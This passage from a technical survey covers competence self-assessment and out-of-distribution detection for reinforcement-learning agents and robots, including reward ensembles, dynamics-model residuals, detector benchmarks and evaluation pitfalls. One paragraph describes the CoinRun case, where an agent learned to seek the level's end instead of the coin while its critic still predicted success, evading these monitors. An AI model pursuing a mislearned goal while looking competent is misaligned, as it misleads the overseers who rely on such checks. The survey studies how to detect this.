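The experiments used a simulated delivery robot on a 50-by-50 grid with three possible destinations. Craters could break the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot had learned a separate policy for each destination with no obstacles present. It chose the destination with the highest forecast confidence. When obstacles stayed where the map showed them, an initial forecast worked as well as repeated ones, and both led to significantly more deliveries than a random choice. In other runs, the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, and event-triggered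 forecasts led to significantly more deliveries than either the initial forecast or a random choice, over 100 attempts per method.

A separate experiment added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. Confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. The rise is useful because a robot that only lost confidence would stay under human control long after a problem had passed. The follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, also tested the method on a real robot and confirmed that the trigger responded to unexpected observations.

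The simulated deliveries were a favourable case because the robot's model was a copy of the environment with the correct rules of movement. Only its map was out of date, and its sensors could correct the map. If a damaged wheel had changed how the robot moved, the surprise index might have triggered a new forecast, but that forecast would still have used the old rules. The next section covers using such prediction errors to detect changed dynamics.

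### Ensembles of reward predictors

A forecast of future states does not establish whether those states are good or bad. A robot that has never seen an obstacle on the road may correctly predict that it will hit one, but not how bad the collision will be. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) addresses this uncertainty with an ensemble of reward predictors.

In the simplest task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the matching action out of ten, and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. Researchers then show the agent pictures of clothes and letters, for which no digit is correct. A policy based on a single reward network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

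Suppose five reward predictors are given an image of a shoe and estimate the reward for answering "seven" at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0. All five estimate the reward for asking for help at about 0.25. An agent that uses the average estimate answers "seven", since the average for that answer is 0.36, while an agent that uses the lowest estimate asks for help.

The method repeatedly draws *N* reward predictors at random, selects the *k* under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on those *k*. The agent becomes very cautious when *k* is 1 and *N* is 20. When both are 10, the method does ordinary averaging over the predictors. The experiments used 2,000 trained reward networks.

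In the first version of their paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain why the networks agree about asking for help. The reward for asking never depends on the picture, and training usually favours small weights, so each network learns to ignore the picture and predict a constant reward for that action. This constant is correct for any picture.

When the method computed a separate policy for each picture, the most cautious agent asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, but less than 2% of the familiar digits. The letters it answered without help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". The high rates for clothes and letters depended on running the optimisation separately for each new state. When the method optimised one policy for all the new pictures together, help requests fell to 29% of the clothes and 6% or less of the letters.

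The networks also had to learn caution. With only 1% of the training digits and some noise in the rewards, putting more emphasis on the worst predictors did not increase requests for help, because the networks had not yet learned that asking gave a steady reward. With 10% of the digits, this emphasis increased requests more than it did with all of them.

The last task was a driving game with obstacles only beside the road in training and on the road in testing. Agents that used the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some reward networks had generalised the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the roadside to the road.

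This version of the method stores a separate policy entry for every state and assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the environment. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that both would have to change for larger tasks.

### Unfamiliar states, changed policies and wrong rewards

A reward or return predictor outputs a number for every state, even one unlike any in its training data. This problem arises in SMARLA when the agent reaches an abstract state that never occurred in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent in such cases but chose to ignore the new states because few occurred in their tests. In an unfamiliar environment, most states might be new, and a monitor that ignored them would have almost nothing to base its estimate on. A prediction is therefore safer to use alongside a measure of disagreement or novelty.

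A predictor can also be accurate for a policy other than the one in use. If an engineer trains a return predictor on a cautious delivery policy and then installs a faster one, the predictor still estimates what the cautious policy would achieve. Fitted policy evaluation can correct for this only if the recorded steps include the actions the new policy takes. Dynamics models depend less on one policy, but they also need relevant data. The aircraft's model learned from random flights, which may rarely resemble those of a planner that heads straight for its targets. Alarms can cause the same problem over time. If a person takes over whenever the robot struggles, later records show the success rate of the robot and the person together.

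A different problem arises when the prediction is right about the training reward but wrong about the goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent and its critic had both come to favour the end of the level over the coin. If the coin is worth 10 and the researchers move it, the agent runs skilfully past it while the critic predicts a return close to 10. Each step goes as expected, so the residuals stay near zero and the agent looks competent by all these measures.

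If the monitor can observe the true reward, the residual at the wall is 0 − 10 = −10, which reveals the mistake too late for that rollout but in time for the next. If the monitor has only a reward predictor trained on the same levels, that predictor may also have learned to associate the reward with the wall. In that case it predicts a reward of 10 there, the residual is zero, and the monitor misses the error. An ensemble of such predictors helps only if some of its members happened to learn that the reward comes from the coin.

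A success predictor has the same weakness if all its labels come from the original levels. To overcome it, the predictor also needs training levels in which the coin lies elsewhere, labeled by whether the agent collected it. A full forecast can reveal the error without such labels if its dynamics model correctly predicts that the agent will run past the coin and the engineer has defined success as collecting it.

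## Detecting unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

The data behind a forecast of return or success limits its accuracy, so engineers often add a detector that checks whether the current situation resembles that data. Researchers call situations unlike that data *out-of-distribution* (OOD), but they use the term for several different things, and a detector built for one can completely miss another.

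### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

The delivery robot might enter a corridor with striped walls that it never saw in training, though the wheels and doors work as usual. On another day, there is black ice on a path that looks familiar on camera, and a command that normally moves the robot one metre moves it only 0.4 metres. Meanwhile, a wheel is wearing down, so each day the robot covers 0.1% less ground per step than the day before. After 100 days the loss is almost 10%, although no single step looked odd.

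| Change | Compare the image with training images | Compare each movement with its prediction | Compare this month's average movement with the first month's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped walls | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Black ice | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it, if the ice lasts a day |
| Worn wheel | Misses it | Misses it until the loss is large | Detects it |

The last column works because averaging reduces noise, as it does for residuals. If a normal movement varies with a standard deviation of 5%, a 1% loss is too small to detect in one step but amounts to ten standard errors over 2,500 independent steps.

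Two papers that report out-of-distribution (OOD) detection rates may have measured different abilities, because papers define OOD differently. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing distinction between *sensory* anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, and *semantic* anomalies, which alter how the environment behaves. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), gives nightfall as an example of the first and a change in tyre friction as an example of the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) counts only semantic changes as OOD. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also counts rare or unpredictable states in an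 unchanged environment.

### Density and distance

The simplest detectors measure how far the current state lies from the training states. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this with the training states' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the robot's speed and motor power have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, $D^2$ is about 1.05. If power is one standard deviation above average and speed is one below, $D^2$ is 20, although neither reading is unusual alone. This combination may occur because the robot is pushing against something.

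This formula assumes that normal states form a single oval cloud. *Kernel density estimation* avoids that assumption by placing a small bump of probability on every training state and adding up the bumps, but it works less well as the number of readings in each state grows. Distances between raw camera images mean little, so engineers often apply these formulas to *features*, the outputs of a network's hidden layer.

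Rare states can also be normal. In two of Haider and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot moves quickly into a stable position and stays there, so the data contain few examples of the opening phase. Density-based detectors gave this phase higher anomaly scores than the disturbances that came later. On Cartpole, with disturbances too small to affect the reward, a Gaussian density detector had an AUROC of 0.27, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

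In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) compute a novelty score by applying random network distillation to features from the policy's own network. They then convert this noisy score into a number that has the same meaning in every environment.

1. They run the policy for 250 episodes in the training environment and average the score within each episode. These averages have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
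2. In a new episode, a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements into a running estimate, estimates the episode's average $\hat o_t$ from the scores so far.
3. They convert the distance from μ into a probability, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

$$z_t = \frac{|\hat o_t - \mu|}{\sigma}, \qquad d_t = 2\,[1-\Phi(z_t)]$$

At three standard deviations, *d* is 0.0027, so about one normal episode in 370 would have an average at least that far from μ. This interpretation assumes that the averages are normally distributed, and it is less exact early in an episode, when the estimate depends on only a few scores.

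Selby and Staley trained an agent on the game Breakout with a black background and tested it with greys of increasing brightness. The ordinary distillation error did not separate the backgrounds well enough, so they improved it by passing the fixed network's output *p* through a sine wave, sin(3*p*), which makes it harder for the other network to extrapolate. With this change, *d* fell below 0.005 after about 50 steps in one example with the darkest grey, and brighter greys gave a clear signal. However, they acknowledge that they chose the factor of 3 by looking at the same greys, and they didn't report whether the agent played worse on them.

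### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns to recognise normal data from normal examples alone, which is convenient when there are few recorded failures. One example, the *isolation forest*, splits the training data at random values of randomly chosen features until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer cuts. If $h(x)$ is the number of cuts needed to isolate *x* in one tree, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a tree built from *n* points, the score is

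$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

With 256 points per tree, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A state that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

A forest trained on single states can't detect a change in timing. DEXTER, a detector from 2024, therefore computes 794 statistics from a short window of each sensor reading, trains one forest per reading and averages their scores. Aljaafari and colleagues' detector, DEEDEE, keeps this structure but uses only two statistics. One is the window's mean, which responds to a lasting offset. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

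$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\Big)$$

The constants *s* and σ set its sensitivity, and it responds to changes in the signal's shape, such as a new oscillation. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, and its accuracy was similar or better in most of the tests with time-correlated noise. However, it needs extra data to tune σ.

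### Scoring each transition with a dynamics model

Black ice is easiest to detect by predicting each movement and measuring the residual. Haider and colleagues' *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) works as follows:

1. Record 50 episodes of the trained policy, and set five aside for choosing a threshold.
2. Train five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each outputs a mean and a variance for every reading.
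3. At each step in use, draw 200 possible next states from each network.
4. Compare all 1,000 samples with the state that actually followed, and take the smallest error as the score:

$$h = \min_{b,k}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat s'^{(b,k)}_{i} - s'_{i}\big)^2$$

Here *b* is the network, *k* the sample and *n* the number of readings. If the samples for the robot's next movement range from 0.9 to 1.1 metres, an actual movement of 1.02 metres gives a score near zero, while a movement of 0.4 metres on ice gives at least 0.25. Taking the minimum allows for events with several normal outcomes, so a door that sometimes sticks doesn't cause an alarm if some samples predict that it will stick.

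Haider and colleagues changed the robots' mass, disturbed their actions or pushed on their bodies, and measured both the AUROC and how much reward the policy lost.

| Task | Loss, minor changes | AUROC | Loss, severe changes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0% | 0.55 | 2% | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 0.53 | 15% | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 1% | 0.58 | 9% | 0.85 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.47 | 12% | 0.90 |

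PEDM had the highest AUROC for severe changes on every task, although a much simpler detector equalled it on HalfCheetah. That detector measured the distance to the nearest recorded transitions, using the state, action and next state. The standard version, which uses only the state, did almost as well on HalfCheetah (0.92). Adding the action and next state clearly helped only on Cartpole, where the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.65.

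One-step residuals detect smooth changes less reliably. PEDM's AUROC under slow sensor drift was 0.57 on one version of Cartpole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah, but it was at least 0.96 on both when the sensors had lost calibration. Aljaafari and colleagues found a similar contrast on Reacher, a simulated arm. PEDM detected a severe constant push with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.65 for DEEDEE. With medium-strength sensor noise that depended on its own previous two values, PEDM fell to 0.51 and DEEDEE scored 0.80, probably because each step remained plausible while the window as a whole did not.

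### What Prashant and colleagues guarantee

Prashant and colleagues aim to guarantee a detection rate. They use five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it using the current state. Reconstruction errors tend to be small for transitions that were common in training. The method records all five networks' errors over many further steps in the training environment and sets a threshold that a chosen fraction δ of these errors fall below. The detector raises an alarm when all five current errors are at or above the threshold.

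They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.05 the detector should catch 95% of OOD transitions. They offer no bound on false alarms.

The recorded errors all come from the training environment, so they show only that about 95% of normal errors lie above the threshold. The guarantee extends this to OOD errors by assuming that they are at least as large as normal ones. This assumption is usually reasonable, but a frozen camera might violate it, because a repeated image may be easier to reconstruct than a real change of view. The guarantee also requires the calibration steps to represent normal use of the same policy, and it applies to single transitions, not whole deliveries.

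Using five networks weakens the argument further. If each error has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. If OOD errors are only as large as normal ones, the guaranteed detection rate is therefore only 75%, and guaranteeing 95% requires larger errors. By the same arithmetic, the detector raises an alarm on at least 75% of normal steps. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, which is why they use several networks. An engineer who used one network and a threshold at the 95th percentile would instead be guaranteed a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but would have no guarantee about missed changes.

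The experiments don't test the guarantee because they measure AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. They do show that the errors are informative. When the physics changed or something disturbed the actions, the method scored 0.73 to 0.81 across four tasks, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. For unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, the method scored 0.77 to 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for Sedlmeier and colleagues' uncertainty-based detector, which scored higher on one task.

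### OOD-RL-Bench

These studies used different tasks and changes, which makes their numbers hard to compare. In 2021, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro published a benchmark with standard tests that use altered physics and corrupted images. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extend this approach to nine anomalies and eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They demonstrate it on one trained policy for LunarLander, whose state consists of eight numbers. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal rollouts and tested each anomaly on 20 more, in which each anomaly began at step 166 of 500.

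Many detectors' scores rise during a normal flight, so comparing late scores with early ones can make a useless detector look good. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a normal rollout with the same random seed. This lowered the AUROC of one detector, Lyapunov divergence, from 0.90 to 0.54.

| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | Mean delay in steps |
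|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest error among sampled next states | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a short window | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predicted next states | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the state | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
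| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Running total of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

The best detector depended on the anomaly. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector never raised an alarm.

| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random errors in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
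| Feature dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Readings jump to a new average and spread | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | The engines repeat an old action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
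| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each is a real state from a normal flight. Kernel density did well on the stuck actuator because the lander soon reached unusual positions, which the method could flag without identifying the fault. Larger changes are also easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC for dynamics scaling was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

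The first five anomalies in the table were made by editing recordings of completed flights. The policy never received the altered readings, so high scores on these rows are evidence only about detection.

PEDM ranked states well but raised alarms very late, because its threshold was the highest score in the normal validation data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set thresholds at the 95th percentile in a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The two studies' averages cover different anomalies, since the follow-up's main comparison used only four. But PEDM's shortest average delay for any anomaly in the first study was 115 steps, so the threshold probably explains much of the difference.

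The follow-up tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten policies for each. Its authors recommend a single network that predicts the next state. The detector computes how improbable the actual transition was, $\ell_t = -\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, compares this with normal rollouts at the same time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}\frac{|\ell_{t-j}-\mu(t-j)|}{\sigma(t-j)}$$

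A more elaborate version, which also predicts the previous state from the next one, had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The simple version did about as well and raised alarms two steps sooner. In tests of the elaborate version, averaging over 20 steps rather than using a single step raised AUROC by 0.04 but delayed alarms by four steps. Comparing scores at the same time step suits tasks that follow a fixed schedule. It would help less with the delivery robot, which might be in a corridor or at a crosswalk at step 120.

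### When novelty and incompetence come apart

Neither of these benchmark studies measured return. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) states the assumption that would connect such scores to competence. The world model and the policy learn from the same data, so the policy should also be unsure where the model makes large errors. This is plausible for large gaps in the training data, but a policy can also perform well where the model's errors are large, or poorly where they are small.

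A policy may handle a situation that its dynamics model predicts badly. Haider and colleagues' severe changes to Cartpole were easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.96, but reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. A controller that corrects its errors at every step only has to push in roughly the right direction, even when the model can't predict the exact result. Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE with noise levels that the creators of DEXTER had defined by how much they reduced reward. On Cartpole, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.90 for sensor noise that reduced reward by 1% and 0.93 for noise that halved it, so how easily the noise was detected was a poor guide to how much it harmed performance.

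A detector can also miss situations in which the policy often fails, because it learns what is normal from the policy's own rollouts, including the bad ones. If the robot gets stuck at the same heavy door in one delivery out of five, its records contain hundreds of examples. The image is familiar and the lack of movement is predictable, so density, one-class and residual detectors can all give the situation a low anomaly score. An engineer could remove failed deliveries from the detector's data, but the approach to the door would still look normal because it also occurs in successful ones. Haider and colleagues warn that OOD detection does not guarantee anything about performance on in-distribution data.

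Even a perfect novelty detector can therefore miss many failures and raise many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deliveries, 100 take place in new conditions and 30% of those fail, while 5% of the other 900 fail. A detector that flags exactly the 100 new cases catches 30 of the 75 failures, and its other 70 alarms are false.

A delivery is still six times as likely to fail after such an alarm, which justifies a brief stop if stopping does far less harm than a crash. Novelty detectors are also useful before anyone has recorded enough failures to train a success predictor. Once a predictor exists, the alarm shows when its forecast lacks relevant data. Residuals can also give early warning. On Reacher, PEDM detected forces that had reduced the reward only slightly. If the robot keeps delivering on time despite alarms about striped walls, the engineer can add those rollouts to the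 detector's training data so that the walls no longer trigger it. Doing this for every alarm would be a mistake, because the detector would also learn to treat recurring failures as normal.

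## Testing whether a signal tracks actual performance

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark scores a detector against a label such as "the physics changed". To test whether the same detector's score tracks competence, an engineer has to compare it with how well the policy then performs.

### Collecting the evidence

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the outcome: the remaining return, failure to meet the standard, or the gap to a reference policy.
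2. Sample states under normal and changed conditions, and record the signal in each.
3. Save each state and run the policy from it many times.
4. Compare the signal with the outcomes, first within each condition and then across conditions.

The choice of outcome matters because two outcomes can rank the same states differently. Suppose the delivery robot's policy and a trusted route planner both have a 30% chance of success at a flooded path. At a car park, the policy has a 60% chance and the planner 90%. The policy's remaining return is lower at the flooded path, but its gap to the planner is larger at the car park, so no signal can rank the two states correctly by both outcomes.

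A random sample of states from ordinary rollouts contains few with the extreme signal values that trigger alarms. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* therefore ranked 2,000 states by the signal it was testing and took seven from each of seven bands, from the top 0.5% to the bottom half. An engineer who samples this way has to weight each band by its true share of states before estimating how often the policy fails in normal use.

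*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four ways conditions can change, each with a gridworld example: the agent starts on a different side, the obstacles begin to move, the rewards change, or the agent's view shifts by one square. It is best to test these changes one at a time, since a signal may respond to one but not another.

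Running the policy only once from each state makes even a good signal look weak. Suppose the true chance of success averages 50% and varies between states with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A signal exactly equal to that chance would have a correlation of 0.40 with the results of single rollouts, 0.81 with averages of ten, and 0.97 with averages of 100.

Restarting a simulator can also go wrong without any error message. The first version of the audit in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* copied the simulator's random number generator along with the state, so every "random" rollout replayed the same future. The second version used 200 rollouts per action and a fixed threshold to check whether two actions really differed in risk. It confirmed two-thirds of the differences the networks had predicted, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. The final version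 used 2,000 rollouts with fresh random seeds and measured the noise by splitting one action's rollouts in half and comparing the halves.

That version confirmed none of the predicted differences in 735 states from three games, which could have meant the test was too weak to detect anything. To rule this out, the audit included a corridor where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a gamble with the same average reward and a known spread. In the corridor, the test confirmed 143 of 147 predicted differences, and the other four states had no real difference. Any test of a competence signal would benefit from a similar control, in which the engineer knows the right answer.

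### Four measures and what they are for

*Rank correlation* replaces the signal and the outcome by their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. With *n* states, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of state *i*, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A good uncertainty signal has a positive correlation with error and a negative one with return.

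| Measure | Decision it informs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Which states to inspect or retrain on first | Whether any of the outcomes are acceptable |
| AUROC | Whether a signal can separate failures from successes well enough to build an alarm on it | How rare failures are |
| Calibration | Whether to treat 0.8 as an 80% chance when weighing costs | Whether the forecasts differ between good and bad states |
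| Risk–coverage curve | How much of the work to leave to the policy | Whether the fallback would do better on the rest |

AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of failures and goes off in 10% of successes. If 100 of 1,000 deliveries would fail, it catches 80 failures and raises 90 false alarms, so 47% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 would fail, it catches 8 and raises 99 false alarms, so 7% are correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases. For this reason, *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts where reinforcement-learning agents will fail, uses as its main measure the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of failures caught).

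A forecast is calibrated if, among the states where it gives an 80% chance of success, the policy succeeds in 80%. The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate in each bin. A forecast of 0.8 in every state has zero error if the policy succeeds 80% of the time overall, but its AUROC is only 0.5. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that much of the improvement in a language-model agent's calibration came from learning its average success rate. Disagreement and novelty scores are not probabilities, so an engineer has to convert them using separate data before checking calibration.

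A risk–coverage curve shows what happens as the policy gives up its least confident cases. With confidence $c_i$, threshold τ, and a loss $\ell_i$ of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

Suppose the robot would fail 20 of 100 deliveries, and the 30 with the lowest confidence include 15 of those failures. If it gives up those 30, its coverage is 70% and its risk falls from 20% to 5/70, or about 7%. Giving up 30 at random would leave the risk at about 20%.

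### How a pooled correlation misleads

Suppose an engineer tests an uncertainty signal in three states under normal conditions and three under shifted ones:

| Condition | Signal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 2, 3 | 90, 91, 92 |
| Shifted | 7, 8, 9 | 40, 41, 42 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between signal and return is −0.96 over all six states but +1 within each condition. A good uncertainty signal should correlate negatively with return, so this one can be used to tell the conditions apart but not to rank the states within them, where higher uncertainty goes with higher return. The rank correlation over all six states is weaker, at −0.54, because it ignores the size of the 50-point gap between conditions, but it also has the wrong sign for comparing states within either condition.

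This signal would still work as an alarm for changed conditions. If failure means a return below 50, its AUROC is 1. But if the robot used it to choose between two corridors on the same day, it would pick the worse one every time. The pooled figure also depends on how many states the engineer sampled from each condition, so two valid tests of the same signal can give different results. Reporting each condition separately avoids both problems.

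Pooling different kinds of failure can also hide a kind that the signal tends to score above success. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores robots' attempts at a task, on 20,992 attempts. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.813. For failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, it was 0.372, because Robometer usually scored those attempts above the successes. For all other failures it was 0.959, and these were three times as common, so they had three times the weight in the overall AUROC.

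### Elapsed time, difficult tasks and repeated measurements

Many simulators stop a rollout when the policy succeeds and let failures run until the time limit. Any signal that grows with time then appears to predict failure. If a robot's successful deliveries all end by step 250 and its failed ones all run to step 300, an alarm set to go off at step 251 classifies every delivery correctly without using any information about the robot.

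*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running a step counter through the same tests as published failure detectors for robots. The tests were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On a block-pushing task, the counter scored 0.971 and the detector FIPER scored 0.712. In another experiment, with 816 new episodes of a fixed policy, changing only the rule for ending episodes raised the counter's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

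They also derived the best score that any alarm based only on time can get. If $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed rollouts that have ended by step τ, the limit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \max_\tau\,[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]\Big)$$

An engineer can compute this from rollout lengths before testing any signal. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of rollouts that Li and colleagues examined.

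One remedy is to pick a step, such as 100, and compare only the rollouts still running then, using the signal up to that point. The counter has the same value in all of them, so it scores 0.5. On the block-pushing task, FIPER's score fell to 0.533 when Li and colleagues did this a quarter of the way through. The quickest successes have already finished by the chosen step, so results at different steps describe different populations. The comparison shows what the signal adds to elapsed time, which is also legitimate information for an operator.

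A related error is to treat detecting a past failure as predicting one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examined simulated robot attempts in which about 65% of the frames from failed attempts came after the failure had begun. A signal that responds only after a failure has begun can do well on such data.

Differences in task difficulty can also make a signal seem to track performance better than it does. Suppose the robot fails 5 of 100 deliveries in one building and 50 of 100 in another. A signal that indicates only the building has an AUROC of 0.78 over all 200 deliveries, but 0.5 within either building. It could help decide which deliveries to accept, but it couldn't show which of those are going wrong. Hathidara separates these abilities by computing one AUROC between tasks, another between attempts at the same task, and a third between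 attempts at the same task and step.

Steps from one rollout are not independent evidence, because they share a starting point, a route and an outcome. For example, 200 deliveries of 47 steps each give 9,400 signal values but only 200 outcomes. Treating the steps as independent makes confidence intervals much too narrow. A *cluster bootstrap* corrects this by drawing whole rollouts at random with replacement, recomputing the measure, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the measure varies. Repeated rollouts from one saved state also belong in one cluster. The interval can be wide when there are few rollouts. In the study of internal features, a failure detector for a real robot had an AUROC of 0.84 with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, based on about 20 attempts.

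### Disagreement on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks physical error. They studied a world model, a learned dynamics model that a planner uses to choose actions, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They measured prediction error, not return.

In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. An image network with fixed weights turns each camera frame into features. A second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the next frame from the features of three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and used the spread of their outputs as the signal. To express errors in pixels, they trained another network to read the block's position from the features, and compared the predicted position with the simulator's.

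Under normal conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error one step ahead. It also identified the worst quarter of predictions at each step with an AUROC of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 when predictions were fed back into the model, as planners do to look further ahead. Pooling all the steps made the signal look stronger, but a step counter then ranked the errors just as well.

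They then changed the world partway through 200 rollouts and compared each one-step prediction with the same rollout without the change. In the table, 1 means no difference.

| Change | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at that step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the error, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery-floor rollouts. No method could have predicted the shove, but disagreement was still below normal two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in the input. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13 times normal, when the lighting changed, which did not affect the physics.

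Block motion does not seem to explain the drop in disagreement on the slippery floor. Disagreement was generally higher when the block moved further, and the block moved almost twice as far on that floor, which should have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement still fell in every group. Disagreement also appeared to fall steadily as friction increased, but this was mainly because the block moved less, and the same check removed most of the effect.

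Their explanation is that the predictors make almost no use of the block's motion. A simple classifier could detect the slippery floor from the same features with an AUROC of 0.77, so the information was available. But when the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, prediction errors changed by less than 3%. Inserting frames from another rollout raised the errors by 6% to 65%. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it and friction never varied, so a predictor could do well without tracking how the block had been moving. All three members therefore lacked the same information, which left no reason for their predictions to differ.

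If this is right, adding ensemble members or varying their starting weights more wouldn't help, although Khan and Šiljak did not test a more diverse ensemble. They propose predictors that infer the dynamics from how objects have recently responded. Residuals worked better than disagreement as an alarm. For the shove, they flagged 85% of rollouts, while disagreement flagged 6%. But a residual is available only after the step, and a planner needs a warning before it acts.

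The study covers three members, one task and one type of world model, in a simulator without randomness. The members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the model's published version. The shorter training could change how often disagreement crosses a threshold, but it is less likely to explain the missing response to motion, because the published version was also insensitive to motion. The result is strong evidence against assuming that disagreement detects changed dynamics, but it gives little indication of how often disagreement misses such changes in other systems.

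### Long forecasts and unfamiliar actions

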